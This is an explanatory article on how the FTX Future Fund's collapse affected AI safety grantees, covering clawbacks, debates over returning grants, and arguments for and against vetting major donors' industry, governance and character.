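# Vetting Major Donors and Avoiding Dependence on One Funder in AI Safety After FTX

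## The FTX Future Fund and what its collapse did to grantees

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. When it went bankrupt in November 2022, the FTX Future Fund collapsed too. The fund was then one of the largest funders of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI from doing serious harm. FTX turned out to be a fraud. People in AI safety have argued since then about donor vetting, or due diligence, which means checking a donor and the source of their money before a charity accepts a gift or starts a working relationship. They have also argued about funder concentration, where one or a few donors supply most of the money of an organisation or a field. Concentration would be a problem even with an honest donor, who could still lose their fortune or change their mind.

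Much of the early money for AI safety came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members think preventing future catastrophes, including ones caused by AI, is among the best uses of a donation. The movement also encouraged "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate the pay. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, was the most famous person to do this. According to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), he set out at 20 to make as much money as he could and give it all away. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and later founded FTX. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that estimates at one point put his fortune at more than $22 billion.

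### What the fund paid for

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and said it could in principle manage $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who had come from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, ran it. His team included Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh.

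The fund spent quickly, awarding $160 million by 1 September 2022, according to Kahn. A full breakdown exists only up to that June, when the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received 76 of these (29%) but only about $20 million (15% of the money). Effective altruism received more ($34 million), as did work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million). Some of the effective altruism money probably helped AI safety indirectly by recruiting people into it, so 15% is best treated as a low estimate.

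Sixty of the Future Fund's 76 AI grants came through "regrantors", more than a hundred people the fund gave budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. Fund staff screened each proposal for possible harms and conflicts of interest and usually answered within 72 hours. Two thirds of all regrants were for less than $50,000, so many of the fund's AI grantees were probably individuals or very small teams with no reserves and no lawyer.

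### The fraud and its aftermath

FTX's customers expected their money to stay with the exchange. Bankman-Fried moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda, which he controlled, and falsified business records to hide the transfers. An appeals court later wrote that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" and had spent customers' funds on real estate, political contributions and investments (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). On 11 November 2022, unable to pay its customers, FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware together with Alameda and more than a hundred related companies. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

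The Future Fund's team resigned that same week. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Within days, former Alameda employees publicly described how a group of early staff had walked out on Bankman-Fried in 2018.

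A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and in 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He appealed, arguing that the judge had kept out evidence that his investments were sound and that people would eventually have got their money back. The appeals court rejected this in June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that customers were defrauded as soon as their money went to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might later return it. ABC News also reported that he applied for a presidential pardon the same week. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. As of late October, the court had set no date for deciding whether to hear the case, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From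 FTX Payouts* (2026).

Customers, meanwhile, have recovered far more than most people expected in 2022. FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution to creditors, of about $900 million, for 31 July 2026, which brought total payments to 105% of customers' allowed claims, according to EconoTimes. That percentage somewhat overstates the recovery, because the bankruptcy court valued claims in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022. A customer who had held bitcoin at FTX got that day's price and missed the later rise. The estate (the bankrupt company's remaining assets and the people who manage them for creditors) was still working through disputed claims.

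### Unpaid promises

The most immediate problem for grantees was that promised money would never arrive. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had received the first part of a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation when the foundation put the remaining payments on hold. ProPublica had other resources to draw on, but researchers who had left jobs because of a Future Fund grant often did not. Our World in Data, a research site, lost nothing because its trustees had turned down a $7.5 million offer from the fund after due diligence. Kahn, who cites the site's founder, Max Roser, for this account, does not say what the due diligence found.

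A grantee with a binding agreement could file a claim in the bankruptcy for the unpaid part of the grant. But the claim would be on the same assets as those of the customers FTX had defrauded, and in late 2022 nobody knew whether such grantees would recover anything.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, was the obvious alternative for grantees. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of its money. It invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the part of the EA community concerned with the long-term future. People who had already received FTX money and wanted to set it aside for creditors could also apply. Open Philanthropy guaranteed no grants and warned that a sizeable fraction of applicants might be rejected because it expected its standard to be higher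 than before the collapse. It records $753,162 in support for individuals who had to change career plans, but lists grants to affected organisations separately, so its total support was larger.

### Clawbacks

Grantees who had already been paid worried instead about clawbacks. A clawback is a legal demand by a bankrupt company's estate that a recipient return money received before the bankruptcy. Clawbacks are meant to be fair to creditors by stopping a failing company from favouring some people over others or moving its assets out of reach.

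American bankruptcy law gave FTX's estate two ways to recover grants. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, in this case from about mid-August 2022. A fraudulent transfer claim reaches back two years, which covered every grant the Future Fund made. For this second claim, the estate has to argue that the company moved assets to keep them from its creditors. That is harder to prove, and estates tend to reserve such claims for large or irregular payments, but a recipient can face one without having done or known anything wrong.

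Grantees struggled to work out their legal position. Some had been paid by FTX's non-profit foundation, which was not among the bankrupt companies. This gave them less protection than it seemed to, because the estate can in some cases pursue money that has passed from one recipient to another. The later recipient has a defence if they took the money in good faith, without knowing of the problem, and gave something of value for it. A plumber paid for repairs has clearly given value, but it is much less clear what a charity gives its donor in return. One grantee suggested that the value was the improvement in FTX's reputation. This is an ingenious legal argument, but it comes close to admitting to reputation laundering, the use of charitable giving to look trustworthy, which can help a dishonest business win customers and investors.

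Grantees also asked whether Open Philanthropy would cover any clawbacks, but it did not expect to. A decent argument against such insurance is that an estate has more reason to sue a researcher who has no money once it knows that a rich foundation will pay.

The deadline for filing these claims passed in November 2024, and the estate appears not to have sought an extension. Under American law, grantees should be safe if the estate had not sued them by then and they had not signed an agreement to pause the deadline. A demand letter did not count as a suit. Other countries may allow more time. One grantee in New Zealand was still waiting for a six-year limit to expire, but was not very worried. For people with small grants, the harm was mostly the uncertainty of waiting up to two years to learn whether they could spend the money.

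### Should grantees have given the money back?

Some grantees did not wait to be asked for the money back. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group founded by Paul Christiano, said it was returning its $1.25 million grant. Commenters cited this when arguing under *If you received FTX grant money you should return it*, a post by a self-described outsider to effective altruism who had accused the community of looking for excuses.

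Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, had taken the opposite view within days of the bankruptcy. He pointed out that FTX paid its electricity bills with the same money it gave to charities, yet nobody thinks the electricity company must refund payments for power already used. He argued that grantees who had done the work had likewise sold something, usually for less than it was worth. Miami had also sold FTX the naming rights to a sports arena for $135 million, and he said the city would laugh at anyone who told it to return everything. He thought people pressed charity workers instead because they were more likely to feel guilty. He also argued that grantees could not have known something was wrong, since FTX had fooled the venture capital firm Sequoia, which had presumably seen more of its books than any grantee. He suggested that grantees who could no longer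 do the work might return some of the money once it was clear that it would reach customers, after keeping enough to live on for a month while they looked for a job.

Yudkowsky called one argument for returning the money a valid consideration. Bankman-Fried had said he was making money in order to do good. If good causes keep the proceeds of a fraud, the next person tempted to steal for them can expect the plan to work, at least in part. Returning the money removes that expectation. But Yudkowsky wanted the repayment to come from people who could afford it, perhaps some future EA billionaire who would repay everything the fund had spent, with interest.

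The outsider replied that the money had belonged to FTX's customers all along. If a thief tosses someone a wallet and the owner then explains that it was stolen, the person who caught it should give it back, even though they didn't know it was stolen when they caught it. On this view, the electricity comparison fails because a grant is a gift, and FTX got no services such as power or plumbing in return.

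Commenters objected that grants are not much like flying wallets, because people apply for them, accept conditions and rearrange their lives. One gave the example of a student who learns two weeks into college that Gaddafi paid for the scholarship. The same commenter thought that returning the money was probably better for anyone who could manage it, but not a duty for everyone. Another calculated that all the foundation's grants together would cover less than 2% of the missing $8 billion. This is a weak objection, since partial repayment is still worth something to the person repaid. Someone replied to it by asking whether anyone would make the same excuses for opera companies. That is a good test, because a grantee who justifies keeping the money only by the importance of the cause is deciding that fraud victims should donate to it.

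The two camps disagreed less than they seemed to. The outsider conceded that it was asking too much to demand the return of money already spent. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, a post by another outsider, argued that grantees should set aside any unspent money until the bankruptcy court could ask for it. The post interpreted Yudkowsky as speaking mainly about money already spent, but he also meant people who still intended to do the work. His comparison is weakest in their case, because if FTX had paid for a year's electricity in advance, its estate would surely have asked for a refund for the unused months.

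Even grantees who wanted to return money had trouble doing so properly, because anyone who sent it back outside the legal process risked having to pay a second time. Yudkowsky warned readers in capital letters not to follow the post's advice on setting money aside without a lawyer, and the specific instructions were withdrawn, leaving only the plea to cooperate with the court. It was also unclear how much FTX money an organisation still had. One commenter imagined a charity with $3 million in the bank that receives $1 million from FTX and a year later has $2 million left. It has spent half of its combined funds, so perhaps it still holds $500,000 of FTX's money, but other accounting methods give different answers. Some argued that grants from early 2022 were clean because the fraud seemed to have begun around the middle of that year. Others replied that FTX's controls were so poor that nobody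 should assume it had ever had honest profits to give away.

Later events help the grantees' side a little. Most of the appeals for returning grants assumed that customers would otherwise lose money, and in November 2022 one commenter put the chance that the estate would recover almost everything at about 20%. Customers with allowed claims have since been repaid in full, measured in 2022 dollars. Full repayment from other sources doesn't weaken the deterrence argument that Yudkowsky conceded, because that argument depends on what the next fraudulent donor expects charities to keep.

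## The case for vetting major donors, and what to check

FTX's grantees faced unpaid grants and the fear of clawbacks, but the first reason to vet donors is to protect people like FTX's customers, who trusted it with their savings. A charity that praises a dishonest donor helps launder the donor's reputation, even if nobody at the charity knows it, and the donor's customers can lose their money as a result.

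Bankman-Fried's giving helped to sell FTX. Sequoia published a profile that called ethical behaviour FTX's competitive advantage, and its writer would rather trust him with money than anyone else in the industry. An FTX billboard showed his face next to a line about making a global impact for good. In 2022, MacAskill put him in touch with Elon Musk as a possible investor in Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) wrote that he hated having helped Bankman-Fried's reputation at all.

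It is hard to know how much charities' praise helped FTX attract customers. The most detailed argument for vetting is an anonymous post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, written in November 2022 and published in 2024. The author thought the praise had played a small part. Customers came to FTX mainly to make money, and Bankman-Fried's political donations had already improved his image. A banker who recommended him to Musk stressed his gifts to Democrats. But a small part in a huge fraud can still do a lot of harm. If charities' praise brought in only 0.1% of the money customers lost, that would be $8 million.

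### More at stake than the investors

After the collapse, many people in effective altruism asked how they could have caught what professional investors had missed. FTX had raised about $2 billion, including around $200 million from Sequoia and $100 million each from SoftBank and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Kaufman (2022), in *If Professional Investors Missed This*, thought this reasoning excused the movement too easily. He did not believe FTX had been an obvious fraud, and he saw its young founders, large profits and Bahamas address only as reasons for scrutiny. He based his argument on what investors and the movement each stood to lose.

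Effective altruism was much more exposed to FTX's collapse than FTX's investors were, because many of its organisations had made plans around the Future Fund's grants. An investor could lose its stake and suffer mild embarrassment. Venture capital firms expect many of their investments to fail and rely on a few big successes, so long investigations may cost them more than they save.

The movement had also tied its reputation to Bankman-Fried. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had featured him on its homepage as an example of earning to give. He had later sat on the American board of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which legally housed several of the movement's organisations and afterwards became Effective Ventures. Kaufman pointed out that an investment of reputation, unlike a financial one, can end up worth less than nothing. Ricki Heicklen, commenting on the post, thought the larger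 difference was that people who had backed Bankman-Fried to do good had to count the harm to his customers as a loss.

Having more to lose is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't make fraud easier to find. In another comment under Kaufman's post, Ben Kuhn gave two reasons to think the movement could have vetted Bankman-Fried better than investors could. It had much more time, because investors in a popular company are under pressure to decide quickly. He recalled that SoftBank had agreed to huge investments in Uber and WeWork after a single meeting. The movement also had access to private information, above all about the staff who walked out of Alameda in 2018. David Althaus added that some members had known Bankman-Fried for almost a decade and had probably spent hundreds of hours with him, often outside work, where people tend to reveal more about themselves.

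MacAskill, who found Kaufman's post very helpful, now thinks nobody should rely on venture capitalists or the financial press to detect fraud. Catching it is often not in an investor's interest.

### Industry, company and character

The anonymous post divides vetting into three levels: the donor's industry, the governance of the donor's company, and the donor's character. At each level, the checker tries to estimate the risk that the charity will lend its good name to a fraud. This risk is separate from whether the donor is nice or how the gift would look in a newspaper.

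A donor's industry matters because some businesses make theft easier than others. Someone vetting a donor would ask who regulates the company, whether it holds other people's money, and whether any government scheme would repay customers if that money were lost. Crypto exchanges generally did badly on these questions, but the author thought "crypto" was too broad a category to judge. A firm that trades its own capital, as Alameda did at first, is much like any other trading firm. An exchange for professional traders serves people who should understand the risks, while one that encourages the general public to speculate can take money from people who don't. A donor's business can therefore become riskier while staying in the same industry, and a check on Alameda in 2017 would have been little help in judging FTX four years later.

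Vetting a donor's company should establish whether anyone there could stop the founder from doing something wrong. A checker would look for a board that meets, a finance chief, someone responsible for risk, accounts audited by a credible firm and a chart of which companies own which. The restructuring specialist who took over FTX in bankruptcy, and who had earlier worked on Enron's collapse, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Many FTX companies had never held a board meeting. Supervisors approved payments with emojis in a chat, and Bankman-Fried encouraged staff to use messages that deleted themselves.

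An outside firm could do most of this, but a community that has known a donor for years may have an advantage in judging character. The useful evidence is mostly about conduct: whether the donor has broken agreements with partners or misled investors, and whether former colleagues would work with them again.

### Character or governance?

Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, concluded after FTX that character mattered more than he had assumed. He wanted people to take small concerns more seriously, because someone who is slightly dishonest when little is at stake will probably do worse when the stakes are high. If he found clear signs of serious dishonesty in someone's past, he would probably not work with them. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, also concluded that people should pay more attention to character.

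MacAskill puts more weight on incentives and governance. He notes that Ellison, Wang and Singh also took part in the fraud, and that he had heard no misgivings about any of them. Everyone who described Singh to him called him kind, thoughtful and honest. MacAskill also cites *Why They Do It*, Eugene Soltes's book on white-collar criminals, for the finding that they often have good reputations before their crimes. He thinks better sharing of opinions about Bankman-Fried might have helped a bit, but knowing that FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer would have helped a lot more.

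Todd and MacAskill differ mostly in emphasis. Todd also called for better governance, and he admitted that character was harder to judge than he had thought. MacAskill seems right about where to start checking, since it is much easier to find out whether a company has a finance chief than whether its founder is honest. He also describes a halo effect around Bankman-Fried, in which people who admired one of his qualities assumed he had the others. A successful crypto investor told MacAskill "He is a god" when MacAskill asked about Bankman-Fried before joining the Future Fund.

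Character evidence is still worth collecting, but after Singh's case, a good reputation should reassure a checker very little, while a record of deceiving business partners should count heavily against a donor. One forum writer usefully asked people who say they have learned to weigh character whom they now avoid. Those who can't name anyone may have learned something only about Bankman-Fried.

### How much scrutiny is enough

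The amount of checking should grow with the size of the gift and with how closely the recipient will work with the donor. A charity that takes one grant mostly risks losing that grant and suffering some embarrassment. People who agree to run a donor's foundation do much more for the donor, because they lend their reputations and encourage others to depend on the money. The anonymous author therefore thought checks mattered most in autumn 2021, before Beckstead and others took charge of Bankman-Fried's giving.

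Making a donor the public face of a movement goes further still, and the author would never do it with a billionaire. Moskovitz and Tuna, for example, have given large sums without becoming the face of effective altruism. Smaller choices also affect how much credibility a donor gains. Jonas V, a commenter on MacAskill's reflections, recalled that some people with doubts about FTX in late 2021 had wanted to leave "FTX" out of the Future Fund's name, which would have been an easy precaution.

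Some fortunes also need more checking than others. A commenter called Jason, writing under Kaufman's post, argued that Bankman-Fried's wealth was risky because it was new and came from a private company that outsiders understood poorly, in an industry with a lot of fraud and very weak regulation. Bankman-Fried had also not yet committed most of it to charity, so his future giving depended on the business surviving. A donor whose money came from shares in a dull, publicly traded company would need far less investigation. Jason contrasted FTX with Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, whose public tax filings show its assets and how much money it has irrevocably set aside for charity. Those filings could contain lies, but they give a checker a starting point.

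### Ben Delo and the 2021 checks

Effective altruism had trouble with a crypto donor before FTX. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) announced that Delo, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, would at first give Open Philanthropy about $5 million a year for grants on the long-term future, including AI risk. In October 2020 American authorities charged Delo and his co-founders, and Open Philanthropy dropped the plan before receiving any money. It had already told a few grantees that Delo was paying part of their grants, so Moskovitz and Tuna covered the full cost.

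Delo's offence was much less serious than Bankman-Fried's. He pleaded guilty to breaking American anti-money-laundering law, and prosecutors said BitMEX's founders had deliberately failed to set up checks on their customers. He paid $10 million and received 30 months' probation, according to The Wall Street Journal's *BitMEX Co-Founder Sentenced to Probation on U.S. Compliance Charge* (2022). President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pardons BitMEX Crypto Exchange Co-Founder Arthur Hayes* (2025) reported.

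The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) responded to the charges with its own donor checks, which it announced in a February 2021 addition to its *Operations update on donations* (2020). An outside firm would research every donor who gave more than $20,000 a year, and TRM Labs would trace cryptocurrency gifts to their source. Lawyers were helping to write a policy for all donors. In a later comment on *Charges against BitMEX and cofounders*, Wise (2020) explained that many potential donors were making money in fields where society had not yet worked out the rules. CEA also worried about spreading the idea that it hardly matters how people make their money as long as they give it away.

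Cullen O'Keefe, a board member of a charity that Delo had funded, objected at first. He argued that if about $3,000 can save a life, a charity needs a very good reason to turn $3,000 away, and that even criminals should be encouraged to do good. He thought anonymous gifts would solve most of the problem, because a gift nobody hears about can't improve the donor's reputation. Max Daniel replied that anonymity is hard to maintain. He said the senior staff who deal with large donors usually also set the charity's strategy, and outsiders cannot verify that the donor has no influence. A secret donor could also pressure the charity by threatening to reveal the gift. A few weeks later, O'Keefe wrote that a private conversation had persuaded him CEA was doing the right thing, but he could not disclose much about it.

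Another commenter, Larks, asked whether the new checks would have stopped CEA from accepting Delo's donations. Wise did not answer directly, but the checks probably would not have stopped them. A standard "know your client" check confirms who a donor is and looks for known legal trouble. Delo before October 2020 and Bankman-Fried in 2021 were both well-known businessmen who had not been charged with anything. Tracing Bankman-Fried's gifts would have led to a famous exchange, but would not have shown whether the exchange still had its customers' money.

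Jason, commenting on MacAskill's reflections, thought such checks were fine for gifts of $25,000 or $50,000 but that tens of millions a year called for a "bespoke" process. He added that when a charity receives credible information directly, it cannot leave everything to an outside firm's standard procedure. That means following up tips, talking to former colleagues and reading the company's accounts. In 2024 commenters were still asking Effective Ventures what it had done before accepting Bankman-Fried's money.

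### What regulators ask of charities

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, also expects them to do more where the risk is greater. In *Chapter 2* (2011), it tells trustees, who are legally responsible for a charity, to identify substantial donors and verify their identities where necessary. Trustees should know what a significant donor's business is and have some assurance about where the money came from. They should look more closely at money from countries with weaker financial regulation, and report unverified or suspicious donations that total £25,000 or more. If they suspect a gift came from crime, they should keep it apart from other funds and tell the police, without returning it or contacting the donor.

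In one of the Commission's case studies, an appeal for medical aid to Iraq accepted large donations connected with improper deals under the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme. The Commission criticised the trustees because they knew about the programme and the sanctions on Iraq, and so should have been extremely vigilant. By the same reasoning, a charity that knows its donor runs an offshore crypto exchange like FTX already has a reason to investigate.

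However, the regulators do not want charities to turn money away lightly. The Charity Commission's *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) says trustees should start from the position of accepting a gift, compare the risks of taking it with the risks of refusing it, and keep their personal views out of the decision. The Fundraising Regulator's *Responsibilities of those who govern charitable institutions* allows charities to refuse or return donations only in exceptional circumstances.

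This is sensible advice for most charities, but it doesn't deal well with reputation laundering. The Commission's 2024 examples are all risks to the charity, such as lost income, weaker support or a damaged reputation. The people most at risk from FTX were its customers, and a charity that follows the list closely could easily overlook them.

### Who would do the work

Kaufman suspected that nobody had investigated FTX on behalf of effective altruism because it was nobody's job. The movement is a loose collection of people and organisations, and each could assume that another was quietly investigating. Some had expected CEA's community health team to handle concerns about Bankman-Fried. Jonas V approached the team but found it short of resources, and it mostly dealt with problems between individuals. Beckstead, who headed the FTX Foundation, was another obvious candidate for the job, but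 he worked for the donor he would have been investigating.

Kaufman suggested using members who evaluate companies professionally, or hiring an outside group. Other commenters disagreed about whether charities should have their own staff for this. One wanted them to hire auditors when needed, while another pointed out that charities usually vet large donors themselves and that very large ones, such as universities, often have separate specialist teams. The anonymous author would also have consulted the heads of other charities, or asked the whole EA Forum, before the Future Fund opened.

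An outside firm could reasonably vet the company while a trusted insider handles the evidence about the donor's character. Both need some independence from the donor, which is difficult when the donor funds most of the field. Jason suggested an organisation that ordinary members, including small donors, would fund and control.

### The three levels applied to FTX in late 2021

When Beckstead became head of the FTX Foundation in November 2021, anyone could have done the industry check in an afternoon. FTX was an offshore exchange that took deposits from the general public with no government insurance. A year earlier, American prosecutors had charged the founders of another crypto exchange, one of them a major EA donor. None of this showed that FTX was dishonest, but it was enough to justify a careful look at the company.

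For that, an outsider could have asked for:

- the names of the board members and the minutes of their last meeting;
- the names of the finance chief and the head of risk;
- a chart of all the companies and their owners;
- the audited accounts, and a conversation with the auditor;
- an explanation of how FTX kept customers' money apart from Alameda's;
- the name of the company that would pay the grants, and where it kept the money.

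A small grantee who asked these questions might have received no reply, but someone about to run the donor's foundation could have made answers a condition of taking the job. The questions about the board, the finance chief and the head of risk look the most useful, because FTX had none of the three functioning properly and would have had to make them up. Asking only whether FTX had been audited would have been much less useful, because it had been, and Jonas V later gave the audit as a reason for having worried less.

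Some of the character evidence was public. Around 2012, Bankman-Fried wrote blog posts defending a strict form of utilitarianism, the view that only the total amount of wellbeing matters. Ryan Carey, another commenter on MacAskill's reflections, recalled him arguing online that stealing was not wrong in principle. This is weak evidence on its own, since many students defend shocking conclusions without acting on them. A checker would have learned more by calling the people who left Alameda in 2018, although by late 2021 some of them had decided that FTX's success proved them wrong.

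## The case against vetting, and whether checks could have exposed FTX

It is easy to list questions for FTX now that the answers are known. Critics of vetting doubt that a charity could have learned much by asking them in 2021, and some doubt that asking was a charity's role. They are right about more of this than advocates usually admit, but mostly about how hard it would have been to detect the fraud, and much less about how hard it would have been to notice that FTX was badly run.

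### Could anyone have known?

In the best-known argument that charities could not have exposed FTX, Yudkowsky pointed out that FTX had fooled Sequoia, which had better access than any grantee. Geoffrey Miller, commenting under Kaufman's post, added that crypto specialists, political fundraisers and journalists at leading newspapers had also dealt with Bankman-Fried and missed the warning signs. Miller compared the movement to a funder that relies on published science and later learns that a respected lab made up its data. The funder could have demanded the raw data or paid experts to re-examine every paper, but Miller thought this impractical, and he thought the same of repeating the checks of investors, reporters and political parties. In his view, people who try to do good with donors' money will sometimes be cheated.

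Jason, in the same discussion, pointed to people much closer to FTX than Sequoia was. Many employees kept their life savings in the company or on the exchange, and its lawyers and compliance staff had their careers at stake. As far as he knew, none of them had noticed the fraud. This is harder to answer than the point about Sequoia, whose investment is weaker evidence than it seems, because an investor might go ahead despite serious suspicions. For example, if an investor thinks a company has a 20% chance of being a worthless fraud and an 80% chance of tripling in value, the investment returns 2.4 times the stake on average. An employee has no such reason to leave their savings on an exchange they distrust.

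A commenter called AllAmericanBreakfast pointed out that the investors' failure is just as discouraging for a charity with $1 at risk as for one with $1 billion. Kaufman's argument about the movement's higher stakes therefore doesn't help here.

An academic's comment in 2024 revealed a weakness in Miller's comparison with science. Before trusting a peer-reviewed paper, researchers wait for independent groups to get the same result, and they ask people in the field. Bankman-Fried's admirers were probably not independent in this way. Miller himself thought that people in the movement had tacitly trusted whoever investors, politicians and journalists trusted, and those groups were likely relying on one another too.

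The objection also overlooks how much a checker could have learned without finding stolen money. Ben West, who worked at Alameda for about three months in 2018, wrote in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023) that he still didn't understand how FTX's accounting could have been so bad when it had audited accounts and had passed investors' checks. A commenter explained part of this by saying that nobody had hired the auditors to examine FTX's internal controls, and that the law doesn't require private companies to have that done. Another forum commenter thought that a reasonably competent forensic accountant with access to FTX would have been alarmed within a few days. FTX might have refused access, but that would also have been informative.

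### Whose job is it to catch fraud?

Unlike prosecutors and regulators, a charity cannot force a company to hand over documents. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) presented the argument that the Centre for Effective Altruism lacked the expertise to weigh the warnings about Bankman-Fried, and that journalists and the authorities should investigate such allegations. One forum commenter suggested that charities confirm that a donor is not under criminal investigation, obey money-laundering law and then accept the money. If fraud were discovered, the charity would stop taking the donor's gifts and might have to return some. It could also publish a description of its checks, so that people didn't take its acceptance of a gift as an endorsement of the donor's character.

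This is a reasonable policy for a modest gift from a low-profile donor. It would have worked badly for FTX, because prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019 but charged Bankman-Fried only after the collapse in late 2022. A charity that waited for charges could have spent three years improving his reputation. His regulators were not much of a safeguard either. A commenter under West's post was shocked that FTX's regulator in the Bahamas apparently hadn't required an audit opinion on internal controls.

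The commenter who proposed minimal checks made an exception for donors who use their gifts to build a public image and gain influence in the movement, for whom he thought it crucial to rule out fraud. Bankman-Fried did both, so even this version of the objection does not apply to him. Commenting on MacAskill's reflections, Guy Raveh argued that checking how businesses are run was outside effective altruism's scope. Jason replied that any charity has to judge the fitness of its own leaders and major donors, and Bankman-Fried had been both.

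### Offending honest donors

Jason favoured vetting but warned that doing it clumsily could put donors off. He thought the biggest risk with most large donors is that they will take their money elsewhere or spend it on themselves. He argued that most people would feel less attached to a movement that employed someone full-time to plan for the possibility that they were frauds, especially if their own donations paid the salary. Nathan Young replied that the movement had probably spent too much time making sure Bankman-Fried felt respected. Jason thought this was very likely true, but said a charity should judge the risk of fraud from what it can easily find out and weigh it against the other ways of losing a donor.

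Checks are less insulting when every large donor goes through them. West wanted due diligence to run "by default", before anyone was nearly certain that something was wrong. Banks ask every new customer for identification, so asking doesn't imply suspicion or take courage. Some honest donors would still leave to protect their privacy, and it is hard to guess how many. But fraudulent donors have more to fear from questions, so they would probably be overrepresented among those who left.

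### Whom do advocates now avoid?

Stephen Clare, the forum writer who asked people whom they had started to avoid, accepted that character deserved somewhat more weight after FTX. But he argued that while it is easy to say how one should have treated Bankman-Fried, it is hard to stay away from someone who merely seems suspicious, before there is strong evidence against them. Avoiding such a person means giving up money or a useful colleague, and it will often be unfair to them.

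Advocates have a good reason not to publish names, since an accusation based on a hunch could ruin an honest person. But to really answer Clare without giving names, they need to say what rule they now follow and which gifts it would make them refuse. For example, a charity might cap gifts from any private company that can't name its finance chief. MacAskill gives a partial answer of this kind. He says that when he thinks about the future behaviour of AI companies, he particularly has in mind the lesson that good people are no substitute for good governance.

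### The 2018 split at Alameda

The best evidence that people in effective altruism could have known better comes from Alameda's first year. Bankman-Fried had founded the firm with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and almost everyone who joined early came from the movement. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023) reported that four executives met Bankman-Fried in Berkeley in early April 2018, offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive and threatened to quit if he refused. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers, failing to tell investors about poor performance and dismissing calls for better accounting. They wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused the next day, and the management team left along with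 about half of the 30 employees.

According to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy about Bankman-Fried's honesty and business ethics. At least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019, and in an email one senior figure wrote that he had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation then under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. Semafor had already reported that the Centre's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda in 2018 and took no action.

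None of the people who gave these warnings told TIME that they had mentioned a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on this scale. FTX did not exist when they quit. But they could have told a charity that several of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues thought he lied to investors.

MacAskill answered in 2024 that he had heard about the dispute only afterwards. He remembered people calling Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return, and predicting that Alameda would fail. When Alameda and FTX succeeded enormously, he concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. He said several people who left had come to the same view, and that some advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or kept a large part of their wealth on FTX. The main investor in the dispute had also kept some money in Alameda. One former employee wrote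 that by 2022 he had "conceded epistemic defeat" about Bankman-Fried.

This explains the lack of alarm in 2022 fairly well, but it doesn't fully answer TIME. MacAskill's list of complaints is about competence, and a commenter asked why it left out the ethical ones. Those who changed their minds also reasoned poorly. They had claimed that Alameda would fail and that its founder was dishonest. FTX's success was good evidence against the first claim but almost none against the second, since a dishonest company can grow quickly by taking risks that its customers and investors don't know about.

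West's own memories don't entirely fit TIME's account. He thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings. But Bankman-Fried let him tell job candidates not to join, and paid him for shares they had only informally agreed on. A charity that phoned former staff in 2021 would therefore have heard mixed reports, and the harshest would have been three years old and apparently out of date.

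### What the forecasters expected

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that scores people on the accuracy of their predictions, give some idea of how risky outsiders thought FTX was. Thirty-nine people answered *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* (2021) before it closed in March 2022. The question's page shows a combined forecast of 2% for a default by the end of that year, while MacAskill gives the March figure as 1.3%. The forecasts for two rival exchanges were higher, at 5% in *Will Binance default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* and 3% in *Will Coinbase default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets*.

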